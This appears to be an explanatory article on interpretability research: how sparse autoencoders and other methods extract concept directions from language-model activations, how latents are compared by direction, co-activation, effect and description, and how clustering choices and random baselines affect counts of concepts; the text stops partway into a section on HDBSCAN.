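# Grouping and counting the concepts in a language model's activations

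## Concept directions and where lists of them come from

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and every layer changes the list a little. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an activation. In much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, researchers treat an activation as a combination of components that each correspond to a concept, such as a weekday, legal language or the name of a city. They extract thousands of these components, group them by related meaning, and try to estimate how many distinct concepts there are. The groups and estimates depend heavily on what counts as a component and how researchers produced the list of components.

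### Activations and directions

A list of n numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with n dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow of length one. To measure how much of a direction an activation contains, one takes their dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the dot product is large wherever the text mentions Tuesday and close to zero elsewhere, the direction is a candidate for the concept "Tuesday". It is only a candidate because the dot product might instead track calendars or meeting invitations.

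The idea is older than today's language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known result about word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this to activations inside a network. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, and when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by a strength.

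Researchers disagree about how much of a model works this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such directions, from a strong version, that all of them do. The weak version has good support, because simple linear classifiers detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. There is substantial evidence against the strong version, including concepts that occupy a curve or a surface (a feature manifold) instead of a line. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

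### Five features in two dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If concepts' directions all had to be at right angles, a model could represent no more concepts than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than that by using directions that overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network. They gave it five input features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in, then varied how often each feature was absent. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

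Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their dot product is about 0.31. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example in which features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. Reading off feature 1 then gives 1.31 instead of 1, because 0.31 leaks in from feature 2.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
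|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. The same rule also works when features 1 and 2 are active. It fails when features 1 and 3 are active, because feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent. No cut-off can fix this, since directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2. The same activation could mean that features 1 and 3 are both at full strength or that feature 2 alone is at 0.62 of full strength. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, so that such ambiguities are rare.

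It is less certain that large language models do the same. The usual evidence is that single neurons (single entries in a layer's list of numbers) are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. But as Barez and colleagues point out, other work has produced polysemantic neurons in networks with plenty of room, so polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition.

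### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

If a model does store features in superposition, researchers still have to find the features' directions. The most common way to look for them is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one layer. An SAE has a fixed number of entries, called latents, which together make up its dictionary.

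An SAE processes an activation in two steps. The first is the encoder. Each latent has its own list of weights. The encoder takes the dot product of those weights with the activation, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. The outcome is the latent's firing value, and for most latents on most tokens it is zero. The second step is the decoder. Each latent also has a decoder direction, and the decoder multiplies every direction by its firing value and adds up the results. In the notation of Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, the reconstruction of an activation is

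â = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ + b

where m is the number of latents, h is a firing value, d is a decoder direction and b is a constant vector that is the same for every input.

Take an invented activation with three dimensions, (1.3, 2.3, 0.7), from a sentence about a court date. Two latents fire. One goes with "Tuesday", has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and fires at 2. The other goes with legal language, has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and fires at 1. The constant b is (0.1, 0, −0.1). Then

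â = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0, −0.1) = (1.3, 2.2, 0.7)

The reconstruction misses by 0.1 in the second entry, a squared error of 0.01.

Training adjusts the weights and directions to make such errors small, but minimizing error alone would not produce a useful list. When there are more latents than dimensions, many combinations of latents can reconstruct the same activation, and most of them use a large number of latents. The standard training objective therefore adds a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the firing values multiplied by a constant that the researcher sets. In the example, the sum is 3.

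That penalty can also merge concepts that always occur together, which affects everything built on these lists. Suppose "Tuesday" and legal language always turned up together in the training text, in the same proportions. A single latent pointing along their combined contribution, (1.2, 2.2, 0.8), would give the same reconstruction while firing at only 2.63, the length of that vector. Training favours the merged latent because its penalty is smaller. The dictionary therefore depends on which concepts co-occur in the text as well as on what the model represents. Levine raises the open question of whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that merely make activations easier to describe.

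Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest firing values for each token. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k. The researcher picks both k and the dictionary size before training. The dictionary size is normally a multiple of the number of dimensions.

### Other sources of directions

The simplest alternative is a difference of means, which is the average activation on prompts that involve a concept minus the average on prompts that do not. A probe is a classifier trained on similar labelled examples, and if it is linear, its weights define a direction. Levine's example is a probe for grammatical number, which tests whether some weighted sum of the activation's components after "The keys on the table" predicts that the subject is plural. Neurons supply directions without extra training, since each is one axis of the space. Lenses tie directions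 to the model's vocabulary. The J-lens, for instance, assigns to each token the direction that makes the model more disposed to produce it.

These methods produce lists of very different lengths, and the lengths have little to do with how many concepts the model represents. Probes and mean differences give one direction for each concept the researcher thought to look for. The model's designers choose the number of neurons in a layer, and a token-based lens has one vector per token in the vocabulary.

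Two methods may also find different things under the same label. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examined how a model declines to answer questions about people or things unfamiliar to it. Setting an SAE latent for "unknown entity" to values within its natural range barely changed how often the model declined; the effect appeared only at values beyond that range. A mean-difference direction with the same label behaved differently under the same tests.

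### Concept, feature and latent

A concept is an idea that a person can name. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any method has found it. A latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues also distinguish latents, which are learned components, from features, which those components may capture.

The literature uses these terms much more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, linear directions, dictionary entries and nodes in a circuit (a diagram of the parts of a network that produce some behaviour). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the word for properties of the text alone, which would exist even if there were no language model. Barez and colleagues use "concept" broadly enough to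 include reusable units of information that no human has a word for.

The three do not match up one to one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe a dictionary of 4,096 latents in which one latent fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about Autobots from the Transformers franchise. Their dictionary of 131,072 has separate latents for these. Several latents can also share one concept. Other latents fit no concept in the everyday sense. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many pick out properties of grammar or word form, such as verbs ending in "-ing". A latent's label does not settle which concept it matches, either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found no consistent way to tell from a description whether a latent would behave as described.

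The number of latents in an SAE is chosen before training, so an SAE with 16,000 latents that reconstructs a model's activations well does not show that the model has 16,000 concepts. To count concepts, one would have to merge the latents that share an idea, split the ones that mix several, and decide whether a latent for the suffix "-ing" counts as a concept. Counting the model's features would also require a reason to believe that the latents match what the model represents, which is a separate and harder question.

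### What "number of concepts" can mean

Even with the terms fixed, the phrase can mean three quantities, which differ for the pentagon. The number of features it can store with tolerable interference is five. The number active at one moment is usually zero or one, and occasionally two. The number found depends on the method. An SAE with three latents can find at most three features, while one with twenty might find each of the five several times.

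The number of features a real model could store depends on its dimensions, on how much interference it can tolerate, and on how the rest of the network reads the features back out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng study this number, which one can reason about without examining any particular model. The number found depends on the researcher's choices. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 latents to 131,072, on the same two models, and Anthropic's dictionaries for its model Claude 3 Sonnet had millions of latents. One can measure the number active at one moment by counting the latents that fire, but in an SAE that keeps the k largest values, that count is at most k by construction. Peng and colleagues set k to 32 for their smallest dictionaries and 128 for their largest.

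### The objection that there may be nothing to count

All of this assumes that a model contains discrete features. The strong feature hypothesis says that everything a model represents has its own direction, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand. If this is true, a large enough catalogue would describe the model completely, and there would be a definite number of features that a good enough method could find. Critics think the success of feature-finding has made this view seem better supported than it is, because finding many directions with clear meanings does not show that everything the model represents has such a direction.

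One criticism is that a dictionary may have no correct level of detail. For example, a model can represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, so that a red circle is the sum of the red and circle directions. A larger dictionary could instead hold nine latents, one for each coloured shape. Sparsity favours the larger dictionary because it needs only one latent per figure instead of two. With further enlargement, the dictionary could eventually hold one latent for every training example, which would catalogue the data without explaining it.

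A deeper criticism is that a system can have knowledge without representing it anywhere in particular. A chess program may choose a move because it searched thousands of continuations. It stores the result of the search, but it need not have a direction that represents the reason for the move, because that knowledge lies in the search procedure. If language models have much knowledge of this kind, even a thorough count of directions would cover only the part of the model that directions capture, not all of its knowledge.

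In the most developed reply, Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are exact sums of a few directions from a fixed list, and if those directions occur in every combination with freely varying strengths, then the list is essentially unique. Any shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must, on some inputs, use at least twice as many entries. The theorem doesn't cover the coloured shapes because they violate its assumptions. No shape is both red and blue all over, and if each colour always has the same strength, nine latents do work as well as six. How well the theorem applies to real activations depends on how nearly they meet its conditions.

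To test this, Peng and colleagues checked whether directions from small dictionaries also appear in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 directions had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 directions. That would be unlikely if dictionaries divided activations arbitrarily. The test used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the token-by-token activations inside language models next. The test also has no bearing on knowledge that lies in a procedure, because an SAE can only return directions, and those could be stable even if much of a model's knowledge had no direction.

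## Choosing what it means for two directions to be similar

Before merging latents that share an idea, researchers need a rule for deciding which ones do. They can compare the latents' decoder directions, the tokens they fire on, how removing each one changes the model's output, or their written descriptions. Two latents can be similar by one of these measures and different by another. "Number of concepts" can mean three different quantities, and the choice of measure mainly affects one of them, the number found.

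### Formulas for direction, firing and effect

Suvorikova and colleagues write the first three measures as cosines, so in each of them 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

Decoder similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions. Since these have length one, it equals their dot product:

s(j, k) = dⱼ · dₖ

In the earlier example of a sentence about a court date, the "Tuesday" direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the legal direction was (0, 0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.48. That is a modest overlap in three dimensions, but it would be a large one in hundreds of dimensions, because two directions picked at random in such a space are almost at right angles. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats two latents as redundant if their cosine similarity is 0.7 or higher. Computing this measure requires only the SAE's weights, not any text.

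Co-activation compares firing values over a collection of texts:

ρ(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] × E[hₖ²])

E stands for the average over all tokens. Suppose that on four tokens one latent fires at 2, 1, 0 and 0, and another at 2, 0, 0 and 1. The average product is 1 and each latent's average square is 1.25, so ρ is 0.8. Firing values are never negative, so ρ lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the formula for an ordinary correlation, the formula for ρ does not subtract the averages first, so two unrelated latents that each fire at a constant strength on a quarter of tokens have a correlation of 0 but a ρ of 0.25.

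The third measure, which Suvorikova and colleagues call causal similarity, compares what happens when a researcher removes each latent's contribution. If F is the part of the model that turns the activation a into output scores, removing latent j changes the output by

eⱼ = F(a − hⱼdⱼ) − F(a)

and the similarity of two latents is

s_caus(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E[|eⱼ|²] × E[|eₖ|²])

A value of −1 means that the two removals have opposite effects. This measure takes the most computation of the three, because the later layers have to run again for every latent and every text.

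### Comparing descriptions

Suvorikova and colleagues leave written descriptions of latents out of their study, but Zhang and Wang use them to measure similarity. For each latent, Zhang and Wang collected the passages on which it fired most strongly and had a language model describe what triggered it. A smaller model then converted each description into a list of 384 numbers, and the cosine between two lists gave the similarity of the two latents.

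Across 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.42 with decoder similarity, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. Latents with closer directions therefore tend to get more similar descriptions, but the angle between any two latents only roughly predicts how similar their descriptions are. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) gives examples for six latents. Their nearest neighbours by description had descriptions that were near-paraphrases, but varied widely on the paper's score for abstractness. Their nearest neighbours by direction had similar scores but were not always about the same topic.

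Descriptions also depend on who writes them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often latents with distant directions received very similar descriptions, in a sample of 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 15.92% for the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. It fell to 6.66% when Claude wrote the descriptions, and to 3.74% when the researchers used a model they had trained to describe latents. In one pair, the default descriptions were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained model described the first latent as HTML and CSS styling and the second as code that fills databases.

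The latents were the same throughout, so much of the apparent similarity came from vague wording. The trained explainer takes the decoder direction as input, which may explain some of its agreement with the geometry but cannot explain the improvement with Claude. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lists other known problems, including descriptions that miss what a latent does to the output.

### Direction and firing can disagree completely

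Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation do not constrain each other. Their proof consists of two constructions that both reconstruct every activation exactly.

In the first case, all activations lie along one direction and differ only in strength. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2, and the other when it is greater. For example, the direction could represent praise, with one latent for mild praise and one for strong praise. The two latents have a decoder similarity of 1 because they add the same direction, and a co-activation of 0 because they never fire on the same token.

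In the second case, two directions at right angles always appear together at equal strength, and each has its own latent. This would happen if every legal passage in the texts were also formal to the same degree. The latents for legal language and for formality would then have a co-activation of 1 and a decoder similarity of 0.

These constructions show that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. The second should be rare within a dictionary trained with the standard sparsity penalty, which favours merging such a pair into one latent. There is also some evidence that the measures agree in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two dictionaries for GPT-2 and found a high correlation between decoder similarity and similarity of firing, at least in the range of decoder similarity that mattered for its experiments. *Beyond SAEs*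 (2026) matched latents of an image model across training runs, first by direction and then by the images they fired on. Both ways of matching ranked the training methods in the same order, but they may not have paired the same latents.

In another study, decoder similarity and co-activation gave very different results. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five dictionaries of 64 latents, differing only in their random seed, on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. With a cut-off of 0.7 on decoder similarity, about 1% of latents counted as shared between two dictionaries. With the same cut-off on co-activation, 29% to 31% did, depending on the topic of the texts. Part of the gap arises because each token activates 16 of the 64 latents, so even unrelated latents often fire together, which makes 0.7 easier to reach on co-activation. Still, a reader's impression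 of how much the dictionaries have in common would depend heavily on which figure a researcher reported.

### From firing to effect

If a latent's contribution is small, removing it changes the output roughly in proportion. The change is then −hⱼJdⱼ, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If J is the same for every token, the firing values and the directions separate into two factors:

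s_caus(j, k) = ρ(j, k) × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The second factor is the cosine between the two directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the magnitude of causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation. For example, two latents with a co-activation of 0.3 have a causal similarity of at most 0.3, however close their directions are.

The transformed cosine can differ greatly from the original, because the later layers may ignore some directions. Suppose the output depends only on the second of two coordinates. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a decoder similarity of 0.98, but only the 0.1 and the −0.1 affect the output, so their effects are exact opposites. If the output depends only on the sum of the coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical effects despite being at right angles.

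In a real model J varies from token to token, but a similar bound still holds if co-activation gives more weight to tokens where the output is sensitive to the two directions. Without any approximation, two latents that never fire on the same token have a causal similarity of exactly 0, because on every token at least one of them is inactive and removing it changes nothing.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how often latents with matching directions have matching effects. Li trained SAEs on vision models from different seeds and paired their latents by decoder direction. Li then removed each member of a pair separately and compared the two changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. The pass rate was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size.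 In one control, Li kept every decoder direction but swapped the firing rules among the latents. All 640 pairs then had a decoder similarity of 1, and none passed.

A cheaper calculation predicts the outcome well. The relative squared difference between what two latents add to the activations is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is decoder similarity, ρ is co-activation, and r is the second latent's overall firing strength divided by the first's. Li's limit of one half corresponds to a value of 0.25. Equally strong latents stay within it only if c × ρ is at least 0.875, so a pair with 0.9 on both measures falls short. Li predicted passes with this formula and was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based only on the latents' decoder and encoder weights was wrong for 57 to 86.

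These rates may not carry over to language models. Even in Li's experiments, the later layers sometimes mattered. The two members of one pair differed by 0.18 in what they added to the activations but by 0.45 in their effect on the output, and this gap remained on new images.

### A latent divided into four parts

Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for "Tuesday" and another has four, for Tuesdays in court documents, emails, news reports and fiction. All five have the same decoder direction. Whenever the single latent fires, exactly one of the four fires, at the same value. Researchers call this feature splitting.

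A latent's energy is its average squared firing value, E[h²]. Let the original have energy 1 and each part 1/4. On a part's own tokens the part and the original fire at the same value, and elsewhere the part is silent, so their average product is also 1/4. Their co-activation is therefore

ρ = (1/4) / √(1 × 1/4) = 0.5

Two different parts never fire together, so their co-activation is 0. If J is constant, causal similarity equals co-activation, because the directions are identical.

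| Pair | Decoder similarity | Co-activation | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and one part | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two different parts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping the second dictionary by direction gives one concept, while grouping it by co-activation gives four. With a co-activation cut-off of 0.7, the original has no counterpart. A part's co-activation with the original is the square root of its share of the energy, so a part needs at least 49% of the energy to reach 0.7. Causal similarity has the same problem because its formula compares effects token by token. The parts all push the output in the same way, but they act on different tokens.

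### Shares in place of matches

Most comparisons of dictionaries give each latent a single partner. Some researchers pair the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. Others give each latent its nearest neighbour, even if several latents share it. The choice seems to matter little. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found very similar trends with both methods, and in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) the two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. But neither method can match "Tuesday" to four latents at once.

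Suvorikova and colleagues replace the single partner with shares, using a technique called optimal transport. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy. One can picture the weights as piles of sand. All the sand from the first dictionary has to move to the second, where each latent must receive exactly its own weight. Moving a unit of sand from latent j to latent k costs

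cⱼₖ = 2 × (1 − ρ(j, k))

which is 0 for latents that always fire together in fixed proportion and 2 for latents that never do. If Pⱼₖ is the amount that moves from j to k, the transport plan is the set of amounts that minimizes

Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ + ε × KL(P ‖ a⊗b)

The first term is the total cost, which measures how much the two dictionaries differ. The second is a penalty that grows as the plan departs from spreading every pile over all the targets in proportion to the targets' weights, where a and b are the two lists of weights. The penalty makes the best plan unique, and the researcher sets its strength, ε. Dividing Pⱼₖ by the weight of latent j gives the share of j that corresponds to k.

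For "Tuesday", if no other latents affect where the weight moves, a quarter of the original's weight goes to each part, and each part receives all of its weight from the original. This describes the split correctly, but the cost is still 1, halfway to the maximum, even though the two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations. A high cost can therefore mean that two dictionaries divide the same content differently, with nothing missing from either.

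Two of the TinyStories-1M dictionaries each have a latent whose top tokens include "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan assigns 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but that same weight makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's total. The percentages differ because the second latent has about 1.8 times the weight of the first, so the first could supply at most 55.5% of the second's weight. A yes-or-no match would hide this difference, as well as the fact that the second latent is less specific. Family words account for 54% of its energy, compared with 81% for the first.

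Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the comparison across seeds on three larger models, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with five seeds at each of two dictionary sizes. The strongest latents, which held about half of the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29% of the cost. The weakest, with about a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. The strong group has only 2 to 16 latents, which fire in most documents, often on punctuation and function words. Thus a few very general latents match best across training runs, while the many weak ones, which probably include most of the concepts a person would want to name, match less well.

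The topic of the texts can also affect how much dictionaries differ. In TinyStories-1M, dictionaries from different seeds differed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals, and all 190 pairs among 20 seeds differed more on the family stories. With ten seeds, Suvorikova and colleagues found no clear difference between the topics in any of the three larger models.

The shares are also sensitive to ε. When a dictionary is compared with itself, the plan should send each latent to itself. At ε = 0.10, it does this for 99.8% of the weight in TinyStories-1M, so the figures for the "mom" pair are fairly reliable. The figure is 73% to 81% in GPT-2 and TinyStories-33M, but less than 30% in Pythia, so the shares of single latents in Pythia mostly reflect the smoothing.

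Splitting is not the main reason matches fail, at least in Li's image models. When Li replaced the single partner with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary, the number of passing pairs in one setting rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. The increases in the other two settings were about as small.

### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
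|---|---|---|
| Do two latents add the same thing to the activation? | Decoder similarity | Ignores when they fire |
| Do they respond to the same text? | Co-activation | Depends on the texts, and runs high for latents that fire almost everywhere |
| Does removing one do the same as removing the other? | Causal similarity | Expensive, and ignores differences in strength |
| Would a person file them under the same topic? | Agreement of descriptions | Depends on who writes the descriptions |
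| How do two dictionaries divide up the same activations? | Transport plan | Depends on the texts and on ε |

Comparing directions is the better starting point for finding the parts of a split latent within one dictionary, because the parts may never fire together. Co-activation is better for finding latents that contribute to a common theme, such as those for legal language and formality, because their directions may not be similar. Directions from probes, mean differences and lenses come without a rule for when they fire, so one can compare their angles immediately but must choose a rule, such as a cut-off on the dot product, before measuring co-activation.

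Decoder similarity doesn't measure whether one latent causes another to fire, and a low value is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied one layer of Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a latent already present before the layer and a latent in the layer's own update together predicted a latent after it. They removed the update latent and counted the effect as strong if the later latent changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases, the later latent had a decoder similarity below 0.7 with both of the others. In a partial check on a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 53.6%. High similarity did make a strong effect more likely. The effect was strong in 70.2% of cases where the update latent and the later latent had a similarity of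 at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all cases.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) matches latents across layers by comparing the activations on which they fire instead of their decoder directions. It projects these activations into a shared space and gives more weight to those where the latent fires strongly. The distance between two latents is then the optimal transport distance between their weighted collections of activations.

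## Grouping directions by angle and by description

To count concepts, researchers can sort similar latents into groups and count the groups. Most group latents either by the angle between their decoder directions or by the similarity of their written descriptions. In both cases, the number of groups depends heavily on the grouping algorithm and its settings.

### From a list of directions to groups

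The usual procedure starts by normalizing every direction to length one, so that only angles matter. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 × (1 − cosine), so a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 1, and a right angle gives about 1.41.

Some researchers then reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions along which the vectors vary most, while UMAP maps the vectors to points in two or three dimensions. This makes clustering faster, but latents that differ only in the discarded dimensions become indistinguishable.

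Next, a clustering algorithm sorts the latents into groups. Researchers usually label a group by reading the passages that activate its members most strongly, or by having a language model summarize those passages. They can then check whether the members have more in common than a random set of the same size, and whether the group still appears when the settings change.

### How the algorithms arrive at a number

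Agglomerative clustering starts with every latent in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until no two groups are more similar than a cut-off. The researcher chooses the cut-off and how to compare groups with several members. Single linkage uses the most similar pair of members, one from each group, and complete linkage uses the least similar pair.

In an invented example, five latents represent Monday, Tuesday, "yesterday", January and Christmas. The cosine is 0.8 between Monday and Tuesday, 0.55 between Tuesday and "yesterday", 0.45 between Monday and "yesterday", 0.48 between January and Christmas, and 0.3 between "yesterday" and January. All other pairs have a cosine of 0.2.

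| Cut-off | Groups with single linkage | Groups with complete linkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

At a cosine threshold of 0.25, single linkage groups Monday with Christmas, even though their cosine is only 0.2, because a chain of more similar pairs connects them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this kind of rule on an SAE for Mistral-7B, linking any two decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.5. Among groups with more than three members, the median ratio of latents to the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the group's variance was 1.67. Five latents that vary mainly along three dimensions would have about this ratio, so the members were neither duplicates nor fully independent.

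With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the directions, assigns each latent to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its latents, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It puts every latent in a group, even if the data have no natural groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a fast version of k-means to group SAE latents into recurring themes in training prompts. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits a low-dimensional subspace to each group instead of a centre, and runs the procedure once with 512 groups and once with 768. These numbers set how finely the latents are divided and don't estimate how many families of latents exist.

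HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It looks for regions where the directions are dense:

1. For each latent, it finds the distance to its n-th nearest neighbour. This is large for isolated latents.
2. It redefines the distance between two latents as the largest of their actual distance and these two neighbour distances, which pushes isolated latents away from everything else.
3. It gradually lowers the distance at which latents count as connected, so that large groups break up. A break counts as a split only if both pieces have at least a minimum number of members. Smaller pieces drop out.
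4. It keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of distances and labels all remaining latents as noise.

HDBSCAN can return a single group or none at all, which is why *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, used it as a check on k-means. The result still depends on n and on the minimum group size. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on text embeddings for twelve topics, with minimum sizes from 3 to 100 and n from 1 to 10. The median number of groups was at least 8 when the minimum size was 15 or less, and at least 3.5 at every setting.

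A quality score that rewards compact groups tends to favour splitting, so someone still has to decide when the groups have become too small to be useful. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) tried merge cut-offs from 0.75 to 0.90 on groups of texts and scored how compact and well separated the groups were. The scores improved as the cut-off rose, but 0.90 produced a very large number of small, redundant groups, so the researchers chose 0.85.

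### How similar random directions are

A cut-off is hard to interpret unless we know what cosines would arise by chance. For two random directions in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages 0, and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

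In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates a value of 0.051 for the 384 dimensions of some models that turn text into vectors. Even a large dictionary of random directions would contain no close pairs. With 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the most similar of the roughly 134 million pairs would have a cosine of about 0.09.

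This standard is too lenient, and almost any visible similarity between latents passes it. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and unrelated vectors that share these high-variance directions will overlap. If directions were spread evenly over only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between random pairs would be 0.1 instead of 0.016.

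Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of baseline can matter in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that what one layer adds to an activation often partly opposes what the previous layer added. Compared with evenly spread random directions, a cosine below −0.1 is at least six standard deviations from the average. But when they compared against vectors drawn independently from the two layers' actual outputs, a typical case of opposition was only about three standard deviations from the average. That is still unusual, but a weaker effect could disappear under the second baseline.

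There are several ways to build a stricter baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used random activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, and separately used differences between pairs of real activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a similar correction when comparing whole matrices, by stretching random matrices according to how the data vary. Even without this correction, the baseline for those comparisons is 0.14 rather than zero. For a dictionary, the simplest option is to compare the latents in a group with randomly chosen latents from the same dictionary.

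The baseline can also differ greatly between models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) represented each latent by the average embedding of the images that activated it most strongly. For a standard SAE, the average cosine between latents was 0.61 on the image model CLIP and 0.03 on DINOv2, also an image model. A similarity of 0.6 would therefore be about average for CLIP but unusually high for DINOv2.

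*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that the cosine similarities between latents' decoder directions and their nearest neighbours were well above the level for random directions, but few were extremely high. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour above 0.97, and those that still fired were atypical. Merging only near-identical directions would therefore barely shorten most dictionaries. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how a researcher treats moderately similar directions.

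### What a UMAP picture preserves

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours stronger links, and then arranges the points on a page so that strongly linked points lie together. Two latents that appear side by side were usually near neighbours in the original space. The distances between clusters on the page, the clusters' sizes, and how tightly packed they look are much less reliable.

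This happens because UMAP measures closeness relative to each point's surroundings, so a loose family of latents and a tight one can look equally compact. If each point is linked to only a few neighbours, even data with no structure can break into clumps. A UMAP picture is useful for finding candidate groups, but the number of islands in it is a poor estimate of the number of concepts. Clustering algorithms that run on the map's coordinates instead of the original directions have the same problem.

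### HDBSCAN on decoder directions

In an early, informal experiment, researchers ran HDBSCAN with cosine distance directly on the decoder directions of public SAEs for two old models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. In one set of runs, the minimum group size and n were both 3, and the setting that stops the algorithm from splitting groups that are very close together was 0.3.

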